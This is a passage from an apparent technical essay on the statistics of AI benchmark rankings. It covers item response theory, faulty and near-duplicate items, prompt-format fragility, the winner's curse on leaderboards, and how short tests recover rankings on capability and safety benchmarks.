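Suppose also that every item suits the models' ability equally well. P(1 − P) is then the same for all items, and each item's share of the information is its share of the total a². The most discriminating tenth are the items with ln a above μ + 1.28σ. To find how much information they hold, weight every item by a². The weighted distribution of ln a is still a bell curve with standard deviation σ, but its mean moves up to μ + 2σ². The part of it above the cutoff is

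share of the top tenth = Φ(2σ − 1.28) = Φ(2√ln(1 + c²) − 1.28)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. With c = 0.5 the top tenth holds about 37 percent of the information, and with c = 0.9 about 60 percent. For comparison, Spagliardi and colleagues measured coefficients between 0.46 and 0.97 on six safety benchmarks.

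With c = 0.9, the top tenth of the items holds 60 percent of the information. The other nine tenths hold 40 percent, so they estimate ability with a standard error 1.6 times that of the full benchmark. For a random nine tenths, it would be only 1.05 times as large. The items outside the top tenth are clearly worse than a random set of the same size, but on a benchmark of several thousand items they could still rank most models well. For the top tenth to hold 90 percent of the information, c would have to be about 2.

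The illustration's least realistic assumption is that every item suits every model. A highly discriminating item is informative only over a narrow range of abilities. An item with discrimination a gives half its peak information when the model's ability is 1.76/a away from the item's difficulty, which is 1.76 units for a = 1 and 0.35 for a = 5. If difficulties are spread evenly over a range much wider than this, highly discriminating items are well matched to a model less often than other items. The average of a²P(1 − P) over the range of difficulties is then proportional to a, not a². The most discriminating tenth of items provides a share Φ(σ − 1.28) of the information, much less than if every item suited every model.

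| Coefficient of variation c | Share of the most discriminating tenth, every item matched to the models | Same share, difficulties spread evenly over a wide range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 90% | 49% |

Most of the information about each model would still come from a minority of the items, those whose difficulty is close to the model's ability, but these items would differ from model to model.

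Real discriminations may not follow a log-normal distribution either, and with a few extreme values, the top items would hold more of the information than the formula gives. But extreme values can also be artifacts of the fitting. If every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, and the estimate of the item's discrimination, a, grows until the software stops it. With only a few dozen models, this can easily happen by chance.

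In a student project, *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, Ramprasath fitted the two-parameter model to results from 42 to 91 AI models on each of six benchmarks. On two of them, MMLU and the medical test MedQA, fewer than 5 percent of the items held over 80 percent of the information. Across the six benchmarks, the more unequal the items' discrimination was, the fewer items were needed to recover the ranking (correlation −0.94). Taken at face value, this is the clearest measurement of concentration on any capability benchmark.

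Some of the fitted discriminations, however, exceed 100. One item with a = 100 has as much information at its peak as 10,000 items with a = 1, and a model's chance of passing it would rise from 2 to 98 percent within 0.08 units of ability. Fewer than a hundred models are too few to establish a curve that steep. The text also describes the information for BBQ, a test of social bias, as low and flat, but the plot shows BBQ with the highest peak of the six. Ramprasath also used the same models to choose the items and to check the rankings. The correlation fits the theory, but the 80 percent could be largely an artefact.

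The discrimination explanation also has to fit the prediction experiments, in which item selection had little effect. If the top tenth of items held 37 to 60 percent of the information, it would estimate ability as precisely as a random sample about four to six times its size. Zhang and colleagues found no advantage close to that size when they let methods choose any items. But those methods were predicting the average score, which counts every item equally regardless of how well it discriminates.

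### Items too easy for the models being compared

Ranking information could gather in a few items because of their difficulty, even if all items had the same discrimination. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of IRT to the results of 12 models on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the estimated abilities of top models such as DeepSeek-V3 were well above 3.0. They also found that, on most benchmarks, the items' curves were nearly flat at the best model's ability, so a somewhat better model would score only slightly higher on those items.

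An imaginary benchmark of 1,000 items illustrates the effect of such a gap. Every item has a = 2, and the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so about 2 percent of them exceed 1.0. For a model with ability 0, the benchmark provides about 830 units of information, only 6 percent of it from the hardest tenth of the items. For a model with ability 3, it provides about 16 units, nearly 40 percent of them from the hardest tenth.

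The stronger model's position therefore depends much more on a small group of hard items than the weaker model's does, and the benchmark measures it poorly, with a standard error of 0.25 units compared with 0.035 for the weaker model. A short test made of those hard items would cost less to run than the full benchmark but could not be more precise. This concentration is a sign that the benchmark needs harder items.

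Zhou and colleagues' estimates are less certain than the mechanism. Their version of IRT has four properties per item: difficulty, discrimination, the chance of guessing correctly, and a ceiling on the chance of a correct answer. With only 12 models, each item has just three results per property. When they refitted the method on random subsets of the items, the new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95. This is some evidence that the estimates don't depend heavily on the choice of items, but they did not repeat the check with different models.

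### Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions

An item with a faulty answer key doesn't measure ability the way the other items do. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to find items that may be faulty. Evaluators who rank models by average score implicitly assume that the average captures everything the benchmark reveals about ability. If it does, models that pass one item should tend to pass the others, so no item should correlate negatively with another item or with the total score. An item with weak or negative correlations doesn't fit this pattern and is worth checking.

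They flagged 50 items in each of nine benchmarks this way and had experts or other reviewers inspect them. On the benchmark where flagging was most accurate, 84 percent of the flagged items had real flaws. In one school-mathematics question, the correct answer is a total price of seven dollars. The automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", even though the question writes prices in that format. A prompt in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench uses "bird" as slang for a woman and asks for a character based on a negative stereotype. Models that didn't know the slang wrote about actual birds and got better safety scores.

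Land and Bikel looked for items that stronger models fail more often. For each item they fitted two curves, one where the chance of success approaches 100 percent as ability increases and one where it approaches zero, and compared how well they explained the results. The second curve fitted better for 874 of the 19,164 items analysed, or 4.6 percent. After comparing assessments from several strong models, a language model judged that 81 percent of these 874 items had a wrong label or no single best answer, so that figure isn't from an independent human check.

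Hu and colleagues report much higher rates of suspicious items. They flag an item when a stronger model is less accurate on it than a weaker one by more than chance would easily explain (at a 5 percent significance level). They flagged 48 to 58 percent of the items on GPQA, depending on which six models they compared, and 4 to 8 percent on the mathematics benchmark MATH, which is close to the rate that chance alone could produce. They treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not as proof of a defect. A weaker model may know something that a stronger one doesn't. On the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, they flagged 4 percent of the items with one family of models and 28 percent with a mixture of families. The questions were the same, so many of the flags must come from differences between the models and not from faulty questions.

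Faulty items can concentrate the ranking information in the sound items, because they contribute little or nothing to the measurement of ability. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* says that several kinds of flaw, including testing an irrelevant skill, typically reduce an item's coherence with the rest of the test. If only 5 percent of the items are faulty, however, the other 95 percent hold the information, so it is hardly concentrated.

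Invalid questions can also change the published ranking, and the change can be large when models score near the maximum. In the GSM8K data that Truong and colleagues used, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. Two models that solve every valid question can differ only on those 88, so fewer than 9 percent of the items would decide their order, and none of the 88 would measure mathematical ability well. Something similar seems to have happened to DeepSeek-R1. Truong and colleagues report that it ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before reviewers corrected the benchmark and second from the top afterwards.

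### Near-duplicate items

Two items that differ only in their names or numbers give almost the same result for every model, so a short test can use either one without affecting the ranking. Near-duplicates therefore help explain why a small subset of items is enough to rank the models, but they don't make any particular item important.

They do make a benchmark look more precise than it is. Fisher information adds up across items only if the results are independent once ability is taken into account. For n items whose remaining chance variation has an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent items is

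n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty variants with ρ = 0.9 provide about as much information as 1.1 independent items, and twenty with ρ = 0.2 provide about as much as four. Adding up their information as if they were independent therefore overestimates the total. A rule that picks the most informative items might also select several variants of the same item.

Land and Bikel found direct examples of copying. Benchmark developers often build on earlier benchmarks, so mistakes in the original questions reappear in later ones, sometimes in many generated variants. One faulty question can therefore count many times in an average.

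It is harder to say how common near-duplicates are. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six theories of which abilities explain the correlations between items, using more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Under every theory, some items were more correlated than the abilities could explain. Near-duplicates would produce this pattern, but so would a shared topic or answer format, or leaked questions that some models had seen in training. The finding is good evidence that items are not independent, but only weak evidence of duplication.

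### One broad ability behind most responses

Items can be interchangeable for ranking even when their content has nothing in common. If models that are good at law questions are also good at chemistry and arithmetic, a chemistry item helps to predict the order of the models on all three. A standard result in test theory shows how far this can go. If the average correlation between items is r, the correlation between the score on n random items and the underlying ability is

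√(nr / (1 + (n − 1)r))

Suppose the correlation between items, r, is only 0.1, so that a model's result on one item barely predicts its result on another. Scores on a random 100 items would still correlate with ability at 0.96, and scores on 1,000 items at about 0.995, so the other 900 items add very little to the ranking.

There is good evidence that a broad ability affects results across capability benchmarks. Kipnis and colleagues extracted a single common factor from their six benchmarks, and its rank correlation with the total score was 0.94. Hardy and colleagues found that a single ability explained much of the results, but not all. They tested statistical models on results left out of the fitting. The chance that a passed result got a higher prediction than a failed one was 0.90 with one general ability, and 0.95 when they added a separate ability for each benchmark.

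Those studies covered capability benchmarks. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the AI research institute Ai2, adds safety benchmarks to the same analysis. Ai2 fitted a version of IRT that allows for several abilities to results from 100 models on 16 benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten come from Ai2's safety suite, but the analysis did not use these categories. It produced two dominant abilities, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety, and both reappeared each time Ai2 reran the analysis from scratch.

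Ability estimates on the reasoning dimension correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Most benchmarks of harmful requests correlated with the safety dimension at 0.84 to 0.91. Some benchmarks labeled as safety tests correlated strongly with general reasoning. BBQ correlated with it at 0.85 and hardly at all with safety. WMDP, which tests for dangerous knowledge and counts lacking it as safe, correlated with general reasoning at −0.89.

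Ai2 kept 10 percent of the questions, choosing ones that separated stronger models from weaker ones and covered a mix of difficulties. This subset gave nearly the same picture of which models were stronger on the two abilities. That supports the idea that a small set of questions can be enough, but it doesn't show that the ranking information is concentrated in those questions, because Ai2's announcement gives no comparison with a random 10 percent. Ai2 also chose the questions from the same benchmarks it had used to fit the method.

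The two abilities don't fully explain results on individual questions. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79 percent of held-out results, compared with 70 percent for a simple rule based on each model's benchmark average. The plain average did slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on held-out questions. Ai2 also warns that other benchmarks might reveal other abilities, and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines how many abilities lie behind safety scores alone, using a broad set of safety benchmarks.

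When most items in a benchmark are redundant, a small group that also depends on a second ability can hold much of the ranking information. WildJailbreak has 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 250 harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too readily. BenchMIRT associates the harmless requests more with general reasoning than with safety. If a group of models all refused nearly every harmful request, the harmless ones would decide most of the ranking, though they make up only 11 percent of the benchmark.

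### Models of very different strength

The average correlation r between items depends partly on which models are tested. It is high when the models differ greatly in strength, because strong models pass most items and weak models fail most of them, whatever the items are about.

Suppose all items are equally difficult and the models pass about 72 percent of them on average. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 14 points, r is about 0.1, and scores on 100 random items correlate with ability at 0.96, as before. If the standard deviation is only 4.5 points, r falls to about 0.01 and the correlation to 0.71, even though the items haven't changed. A study that tests a short benchmark on everything from tiny models to the best available ones will therefore get better results than one that tests it on close competitors.

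Researchers often have good reasons to include weak models. Zhou and colleagues added several because strong models alone would pass most items, which would hide differences in how well the items discriminate between models. Public leaderboards also include a wide range of models because anyone can submit a model of any size. Hardy and colleagues attribute about 40 percent of the variation in scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard to model size. Almost any set of reasonable questions could recover that part of the ranking.

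Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less evidence about the items than 4,000 independent models would. Land and Bikel avoided this problem by excluding models whose results were too similar to another model's.

When only the strongest models are compared, the items are less interchangeable and the ranking information gathers in fewer of them. These models' true scores are closer together, so chance affects their order more and a random sample of a given size recovers it less well. They also all answer the easy items correctly, so those items have zero variance, and the remaining information shifts towards the hardest questions and the faulty ones. For example, almost any few hundred items from a benchmark might reproduce the ranking of a hundred varied models, even though a few dozen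 particular items determine which of the top five comes first.

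## Are the orderings that a few items decide real?

If a few dozen items decide which of the top five models comes first, the order may depend on which items the benchmark happened to include. A real order would stay much the same on other questions of the same kind, and on the same questions in another reasonable format. The broad order of a leaderboard, which small subsets of items recover well, is much more stable than the order of neighbouring models or which model comes first.

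### The broad order and the top of the list

Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by an estimate of general ability. The estimate excludes strengths specific to one benchmark and adjusts for differences linked to a model's size, contributor and type of training. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the published one and a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about 17 percent of pairs changed order. About 90 percent of the models in the top decile stayed there, as did 64 percent of those in the bottom 1 percent. Only one of the roughly 43 models in the published top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent.

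That is far more movement at the top than would be expected from the overall correlation. If the two sets of scores followed a joint bell curve with a rank correlation of 0.86, about half of the top 1 percent would stay there. Hardy and colleagues conclude that top positions are very sensitive to noise from circumstances such as who submitted a model and how they tuned it.

Noise probably doesn't explain all of the movement. The published score averages six benchmarks, one of which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A model tuned to follow instructions gains points there, and most of those points don't count towards an estimate of general ability, although the skill is real. The estimate also uses each model's size and contributor, which presumably pulls an unusual model towards the average for similar models. So which models make the top 1 percent depends heavily on how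 one defines and estimates ability, but that doesn't mean 42 of the 43 models were lucky.

### Luck in the choice of questions

The effect of luck is easier to isolate if the scoring method stays the same and only the questions change. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger supply of similar tasks. Any one model's score is as likely to be too high as too low. But the highest of many scores is usually too high, because the sample probably happened to suit the model in first place. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

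Suppose ten models would each pass 75 percent of an endless supply of tasks. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of 1.9 points. If the models' failures are unrelated, the highest of the ten scores will be about 78 percent on average, three points above the true pass rate, and the leaderboard will rank all ten models even though they are equally good. Real models tend to fail the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller.

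To estimate the inflation on a real leaderboard, Xu and colleagues draw m tasks at random from the N in the benchmark, with replacement, and rank all the models again on the tasks drawn. They note how far the new leader's score exceeds the same model's score on the whole benchmark, repeat this thousands of times, and scale the average down to the noise level of the full benchmark:

estimated inflation = √(m/N) × average of (leader's score on the m tasks − its score on all N tasks)

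They draw fewer tasks than the benchmark has (268 for a benchmark of 500) because the usual method of drawing the full number is unreliable when models are tied or nearly tied.

Xu and colleagues' main example is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Their February 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard has 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2 percent. They estimate the inflation at 0.90 points, or four to five tasks. In the repeated draws, each of the two leaders took about 30 percent of the first places, and the third entry, only two tasks behind them, took 26 percent. They also give each entry an interval that covers at least 80 percent of its ranks in the draws. The two leaders' intervals run from first to sixth. Thirteen entries have intervals that include sixth place, and Xu and colleagues treat these as one leading tier. With 95 percent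 intervals, the tier grows to 24.

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or only four tasks. Seven of the rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.90 points. This comparison is rough, because the estimate is for the 2026 leaderboard and measures inflation in a single score, not uncertainty in the gap between two.

Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and on 12 of them several models shared the leading tier. The inflation was largest on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models shared that tier. Xu and colleagues also checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The leader's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced the difference to 0.73. Under their assumptions,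 the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it requires four times as many tasks.

### The same questions in 26 formats

A longer benchmark doesn't help if the ranking depends on how evaluators ask the questions. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested this on 12 open-weight models from four families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 3,679 four-option questions in 26 configurations. The questions came from MMLU, ARC (science), HellaSwag (common sense) and TruthfulQA (truthfulness).

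In 24 of the configurations, the prompt lists the options and the model writes a letter or a digit. These combine four prompt formats with six orders of the options. In the other two, the prompt contains only the question. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation and takes the most likely one as the model's answer. All 26 resemble configurations in published evaluations, and none is designed to induce wrong answers. The models always produced their most likely output, so their answers did not vary randomly.

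An item is config-fragile for a model if the model passes it in some of the 26 configurations and fails it in others, and stable otherwise. The average item was config-fragile for 85 percent of the models. gemma4-31b led under the reference configuration with 88 percent, but its score ranged from 31 to 89 percent across configurations.

Four of the 12 models came first in at least one configuration, and eight reached the top three. The table shows where the first places came from.

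| Configurations | Model in first place | Lead over the second model, in items |
|---|---|---|
| Options lettered "A." (6) | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 158 to 206 |
| Options lettered "(A)" (6) | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 187 to 240 |
| Options numbered 1 to 4 (6) | qwen3-14b in all 6 | 91 to 292 |
| Options lettered "A)", with an instruction to read carefully (6) | gemma4-31b in 4, qwen3-14b in 2 | 7 to 27 |
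| Likelihood of each option, no labels (2) | llama3.3-70b in 1, mixtral-8x7b in 1 | 1 and 3 |

Two of the four models therefore owe their first places to one item and three items respectively, and a reader could fairly ignore those first places. The number of models that come first also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and falls to three without TruthfulQA. The change from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b is harder to dismiss, because both win by large margins. With letters, gemma4-31b leads by more than 150 items, but with digits it ranks third or lower.

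Not all of the configurations measure knowledge equally well. When the answer options were labeled with digits, the winning score was never above 63 percent, although gemma4-31b answered 88 percent of the same questions correctly with letters. The grading program counts an answer as wrong if it can't find a digit in it, and the model may write at most eight tokens (words or parts of words), so some models may have known the answer but broken the format. Parupudi recorded how often models broke the format but didn't separate these failures from wrong answers. If an evaluator accepted only lettered options, gemma4-31b would rank first in 16 of 18 configurations and trail by 10 and 22 items in the other two.

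A change of format can disturb the broad order as well as the top places, at least among these 12 models. On average, the ranking in another configuration had a Kendall correlation of only 0.42 with the reference ranking, so about 29 percent of the pairs changed order. The lowest correlation was −0.09, which means the two rankings were essentially unrelated.

### What the fragile items' share of the gap shows

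Parupudi goes further and argues that the order of neighbouring models is an artefact of fragile items. Parupudi divides the gap between each pair of neighbours on the reference leaderboard into a part from items that are stable for both models and a part from the rest. Ten of the 11 pairs have a gap, and config-fragile items account for 95.7 percent of it on average. On the items that are stable for both models, five of the 11 pairs have identical results and four differ on a single item. In the other two pairs, each model gets some items right that the other gets wrong, but their scores are equal.

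The items that are not stable for both models account for 95.7 percent of the gap, but they also make up about 96 percent of the benchmark, so the figure does not show that a special group of items decides the order. The number of items stable for both models ranges from 72 to 336, and for the ten pairs with a gap it averages about 154, or 4 percent of the benchmark.

That average gives a gap of three items the same weight as a gap of 300. Pooling the items from all ten gaps raises the fragile share to 99.7 percent. The gaps come to about 1,200 items, of which only four are stable. If the gaps were spread evenly over the benchmark, about 50 of them would be stable. The stable items contribute less than their share, but this could follow from the definition alone. Two models can differ on a jointly stable item only if one passes it in all 26 configurations and the other fails it in all 26.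 A strong model fails very few items that consistently; gemma4-31b fails only about 2 percent of the items in all 26 configurations.

An invented example shows how the test can mislead. Suppose 5 percent of the 3,679 items are trivial. On the rest, model A has a 90 percent chance of passing and model B an 85 percent chance, independently in each configuration. A will lead by about 175 items in a typical configuration and will almost certainly be ahead in all 26 configurations. But neither model will fail any item 26 times in a row, so the models tie on the items that are stable for both, because both pass them. The whole gap therefore comes from fragile items, even though A is the better model.

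In the study, the last-placed model, llama3.2-3b, didn't outscore mixtral-8x7b in any of the 26 configurations. But fragile items account for 100 percent of the gap between the two models, and Parupudi counts their order as manufactured.

The number of configurations that reverse a pair is better evidence. Gemma4-12b and qwen3-14b, three items apart on the reference leaderboard, change order in 21 of the 25 other configurations. A pair 12 items apart reverses in 17. Pairs with larger gaps generally reverse less often, but one pair 4.8 points apart, or about 177 items, still reverses in 12. These counts support the claim that the order of neighbouring models often depends on the configuration, without assuming that stable items are the only fair basis for comparison.

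### Does a shorter test make the problem worse?

Methods for shortening benchmarks select informative items, and Parupudi finds that these tend to be fragile. An item's discrimination, measured as the correlation between the models' results on it and their overall scores, correlates with its fragility at 0.28. The 100 most discriminating items are fragile for 96 percent of the models on average, compared with 85 percent for all items. Parupudi infers that a compressed benchmark keeps the fragile items and depends more on the configuration than the full benchmark does.

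A link of this kind is to be expected. Suppose a model passes an item with probability P in each configuration, independently. The chance that two configurations give different results is

2P(1 − P)

and the item's Fisher information is a²P(1 − P), which contains the same product. On the informative items, those close to the model's level, a small change is also more likely to tip the result. A test that avoided fragile items would therefore lose much of its power to rank models. Formats also have systematic effects that this simple case leaves out, such as a model's trouble with digits.

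To test whether the link makes short tests worse, Parupudi counts the models that come first in at least one configuration. The count is 4 on the full benchmark, 5.1 on average for 100 random items and 5.7 for the 100 most discriminating items. About two thirds of the increase from 4 to 5.7 therefore comes from having fewer items rather than from how they were chosen.

The remaining third is less certain. With only 12 models, many items have the same estimated discrimination. Only 36 items lie above the cutoff for the top 100, and 102 items tie for the other 64 places. Depending on how Parupudi broke the ties, between four and seven models came first at least once. In all eight repetitions of the whole analysis, however, the discriminating items produced more first-placed models than random items did, by 0.6 to 0.9 on average. The effect seems real but small.

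This finding may not carry over to the published methods, which don't simply take the most discriminating items. Maia Polo and colleagues, for example, pick items that represent clusters of similar ones, and Kipnis and colleagues look for items suited to the whole range of ability. Counting the models that place first also ignores every other position in the ranking. A better test would compare whole rankings across configurations, on a chosen subset and on random subsets of the same size. The study's released item-level results would make this comparison possible. For now, the evidence supports a warning about short tests in general more than one about informative items.

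These effects may also differ in size for the strongest commercial models, which Parupudi didn't test. Those models may be better at keeping to a format. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, so it provides no direct evidence about programming tasks or open-ended replies.

### Errors that many items share

A model that handles a format badly loses points on many items at once. Its results on those items are therefore not independent, even after accounting for its ability, which violates item response theory's assumption of local independence. Hardy and colleagues found correlations between items that none of their six theories of ability could explain, and these correlations extended across benchmarks.

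Hardy and colleagues also show how an unmeasured trait, such as how well a model keeps to the answer format, can produce this pattern. If the trait has variance σ² and affects items j and k with strengths b_j and b_k, it adds b_j b_k σ² to the covariance between them. The consequence for a ranking is easy to work out. Suppose every item has an independent error with variance s² and the trait affects all items with the same strength b. The error in a model's average score over n items then has variance

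s²/n + b²σ²

Adding items shrinks s²/n but doesn't change b²σ², the variance of the shared error. If s² is 0.2 and the shared error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the total error has a standard deviation of 4.9 points with 100 items, 2.4 with 1,000 and still more than 2 with 10,000. Beyond about 500 items, most of the variance comes from the shared error.

Xu and colleagues calculate rank intervals that include only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. They treat the models' responses and the grading as fixed, so the intervals are too narrow for a claim about how models would rank in a different format or with a different judge model scoring the responses.

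### A leader that two votes can replace

On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes changes the leader, and removing three is enough to change which models are in the top five. Huang and colleagues' figures are sound apart from small slips. The paper's abstract gives two votes as 0.003 percent of the total, but they are 0.0035 percent. One passage names GPT-4-1106-preview as the original leader, while another puts it second. Second place must be right, because the two removed votes were losses by that model and removing them could only raise its score. The data come from a historical release, not the current leaderboard.

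The scoring method helps to explain how two votes can matter. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j depends on the difference between their scores θ:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Each vote pulls a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and this predicted chance. A loss to an equal opponent pulls with a strength of 0.5, and a loss to an opponent that the model should beat 95 percent of the time pulls with a strength of 0.95. The two removed votes were upsets of this second kind. On a benchmark scored by plain averages, all items have equal weight.

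Upsets alone can change the leader only because its lead is tiny. Even over 1,000 votes against equal opponents, a model's number of wins varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 16, so a lead that two votes can erase is much too small to show which model people would prefer in a new set of votes. Rankings that don't rely on human votes can also depend on a few results. When language models judged the answers, nine of 49,938 judgements were enough to change the leader. In data on professional basketball, 17 of 109,892 games were enough.

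### What a lead of a few items licenses

A lead of four items is real in the sense that one system did solve four more of these 500 tasks than the other, in one test run with this configuration.

A claim about similar questions needs more than the size of the lead. Suppose the leader passes x items that its rival fails, and the rival passes y items that the leader fails. If the two were equally good, the lead x − y would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(x + y), so the quantity to look at is

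z = (x − y) / √(x + y)

In the earlier example of a 1,000-item benchmark, A alone passed 17 items and B alone passed 13. A's lead of four gives a z of 0.73, and two equally good models that disagreed on 30 items would differ by at least four about 58 percent of the time. To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, A's lead would have to be 12 (21 items to 9). If the models disagreed on 100 items, it would have to be 22. A smaller lead can therefore separate two models that pass and fail mostly the same items than two that disagree on many.

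This calculation applies to two models chosen in advance. A model chosen because it came first among 173 needs a larger lead, since the best of many scores is usually inflated. If the rank intervals of several leading models overlap, an evaluator can fairly report that they share the leading tier, but not which is best.

Results from one test format can't show that two models would rank in the same order in another. The evaluator has to rerun the test with changes such as different option labels and a different way of reading the answers. If each model leads in a different format, and the evaluator considers the formats equally good, the results don't show that either model is better, even if each lead is more than a hundred items.

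An unresolved order often matters little to someone choosing a model to use. If two models' true scores on the relevant tasks differ by half a point, either will do about equally well, and the person can choose by price or speed. But a developer who wants to show that a new training method works needs the model's lead to be real.

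## Do safety benchmarks show the same concentration?

Two 2026 studies measured how much individual items contribute to rankings on safety benchmarks. In both, a short test reproduced most of the ranking. The evidence that rankings depend on a few particular items is much weaker, except on benchmarks where nearly all models score close to the maximum.

### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues analysed six benchmarks. In four, models reply in free text to dangerous requests. AIR-Bench 2024 covers 314 categories of risk, and Anthropic Red Team contains dialogues in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. HarmBench asks directly for harmful help, and SimpleSafetyTests is a quick screen of 100 prompts. Results for these four came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard on which language models judge the replies. Spagliardi and colleagues counted a reply as safe only if it got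 the highest safety rating.

The other two are multiple-choice tests. SafetyBench covers seven areas of safety. The biology part of WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Spagliardi and colleagues ran both tests themselves on 29 models, which took a day and cost about $100.

For each benchmark, they fitted the two-parameter model and calculated the coefficient of variation of the items' discrimination. They then held out ten models at a time and ranked them with Fluid Benchmarking's adaptive tests. The table shows how many items these tests needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, and the correlation reached with the same number of randomly chosen items.

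| Benchmark | Models | Items | Coefficient of variation of discrimination | Implied share of information in the top tenth of items | Adaptive items needed for 0.90 | Correlation with as many random items | Last length tried before random items caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 | 64% | 78 (6%) | 0.86 | 234 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 | 62% | Only 0.82 at 3,000 | 0.97 | 68 |
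| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 61% | 6 (0.1%) | 0.73 | 38 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 49% | 51 (5%) | 0.78 | 260 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 0.61 | 44% | 17 (4%) | 0.92 | 9 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 0.46 | 34% | 20 (20%) | 0.75 | 63 |

The implied shares come from putting the measured coefficients into the log-normal formula given earlier. Spagliardi and colleagues did not measure the shares. The formula assumes that every item's difficulty matches every model's ability. If the items' difficulties vary widely instead, the shares fall to between 20 percent (SimpleSafetyTests) and 32 percent (WMDP).

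On four of the six benchmarks, the adaptive tests reached 0.90 with fewer than 10 percent of the items. On SafetyBench, about 556 randomly chosen items, or 5 percent, were enough to reach it. Only SimpleSafetyTests, which has just 100 items, needed a larger share. The figure that Spagliardi and colleagues quote for capability benchmarks therefore also holds for five of their six safety benchmarks, if it means only that fewer than 10 percent of the items are enough to recover the broad ranking.

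However, a correlation of 0.90 is a loose standard. If a short test ranked ten models but swapped every neighbouring pair (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), its Spearman correlation with the true ranking would still be 0.94.

A fixed subset, the same for every model, usually needed more items than an adaptive test. The best IRT-based fixed method repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the total uncertainty about the calibration models' abilities. It needed about 0.2 percent of AIR-Bench, or roughly 11 items, but 8 to 20 percent of Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and WMDP.

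### How many random items one chosen item replaces

The gap between 0.91 and 0.73 on AIR-Bench is hard to compare with the gap between 0.90 and 0.86 on WMDP, because the tests differ in length and correlations bunch together near 1. The earlier formula for the correlation between a random test and ability gives a common scale. Rearranged, it says that the number of random items needed for a correlation of ρ is proportional to

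ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

For AIR-Bench, this quantity is 4.8 for adaptive items (a correlation of 0.91) and 1.14 for random ones (0.73), so each adaptive item was as informative as about 4.2 random ones. The same ratio is 3.7 on SimpleSafetyTests, 3.1 on Anthropic Red Team, 1.5 on WMDP, 0.8 on HarmBench and 0.1 on SafetyBench. These results are rough because the formula is for an ordinary correlation with ability, and these are rank correlations with the full score.

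The six benchmarks show no sign that differences in discrimination are the main reason for the adaptive tests' success. If they were, the advantage should be largest on WMDP and SafetyBench and smallest on SimpleSafetyTests, giving a positive correlation between the coefficient of variation and the advantage. The rank correlation is −0.31, though six benchmarks are too few to establish a negative relationship. Spagliardi and colleagues offer the coefficient as a rule of thumb for when adaptive testing will help, but acknowledge that SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench don't fit it.

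### Benchmarks that most models nearly max out

SimpleSafetyTests has the most uniform discrimination of the six, yet choosing items carefully helped a lot. A likely reason is that most models respond safely to most of the prompts, so many items provide little information however sharply they discriminate, and the coefficient of variation does not measure this.

Spagliardi and colleagues' results with a different selection method support this explanation. They adapted a method called DISCO to select the items on which the models split most evenly between safe and unsafe responses, regardless of the items' discrimination. On SimpleSafetyTests, the ranking from 20 items chosen this way had a correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking, slightly better than the adaptive test. With 63 items the correlation was 1.00 to two decimal places, compared with 0.96 for 63 random items. The other 37 prompts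 therefore added almost nothing to the ranking of the held-out models. This is close to concentration, but 63 items are well over half of the benchmark.

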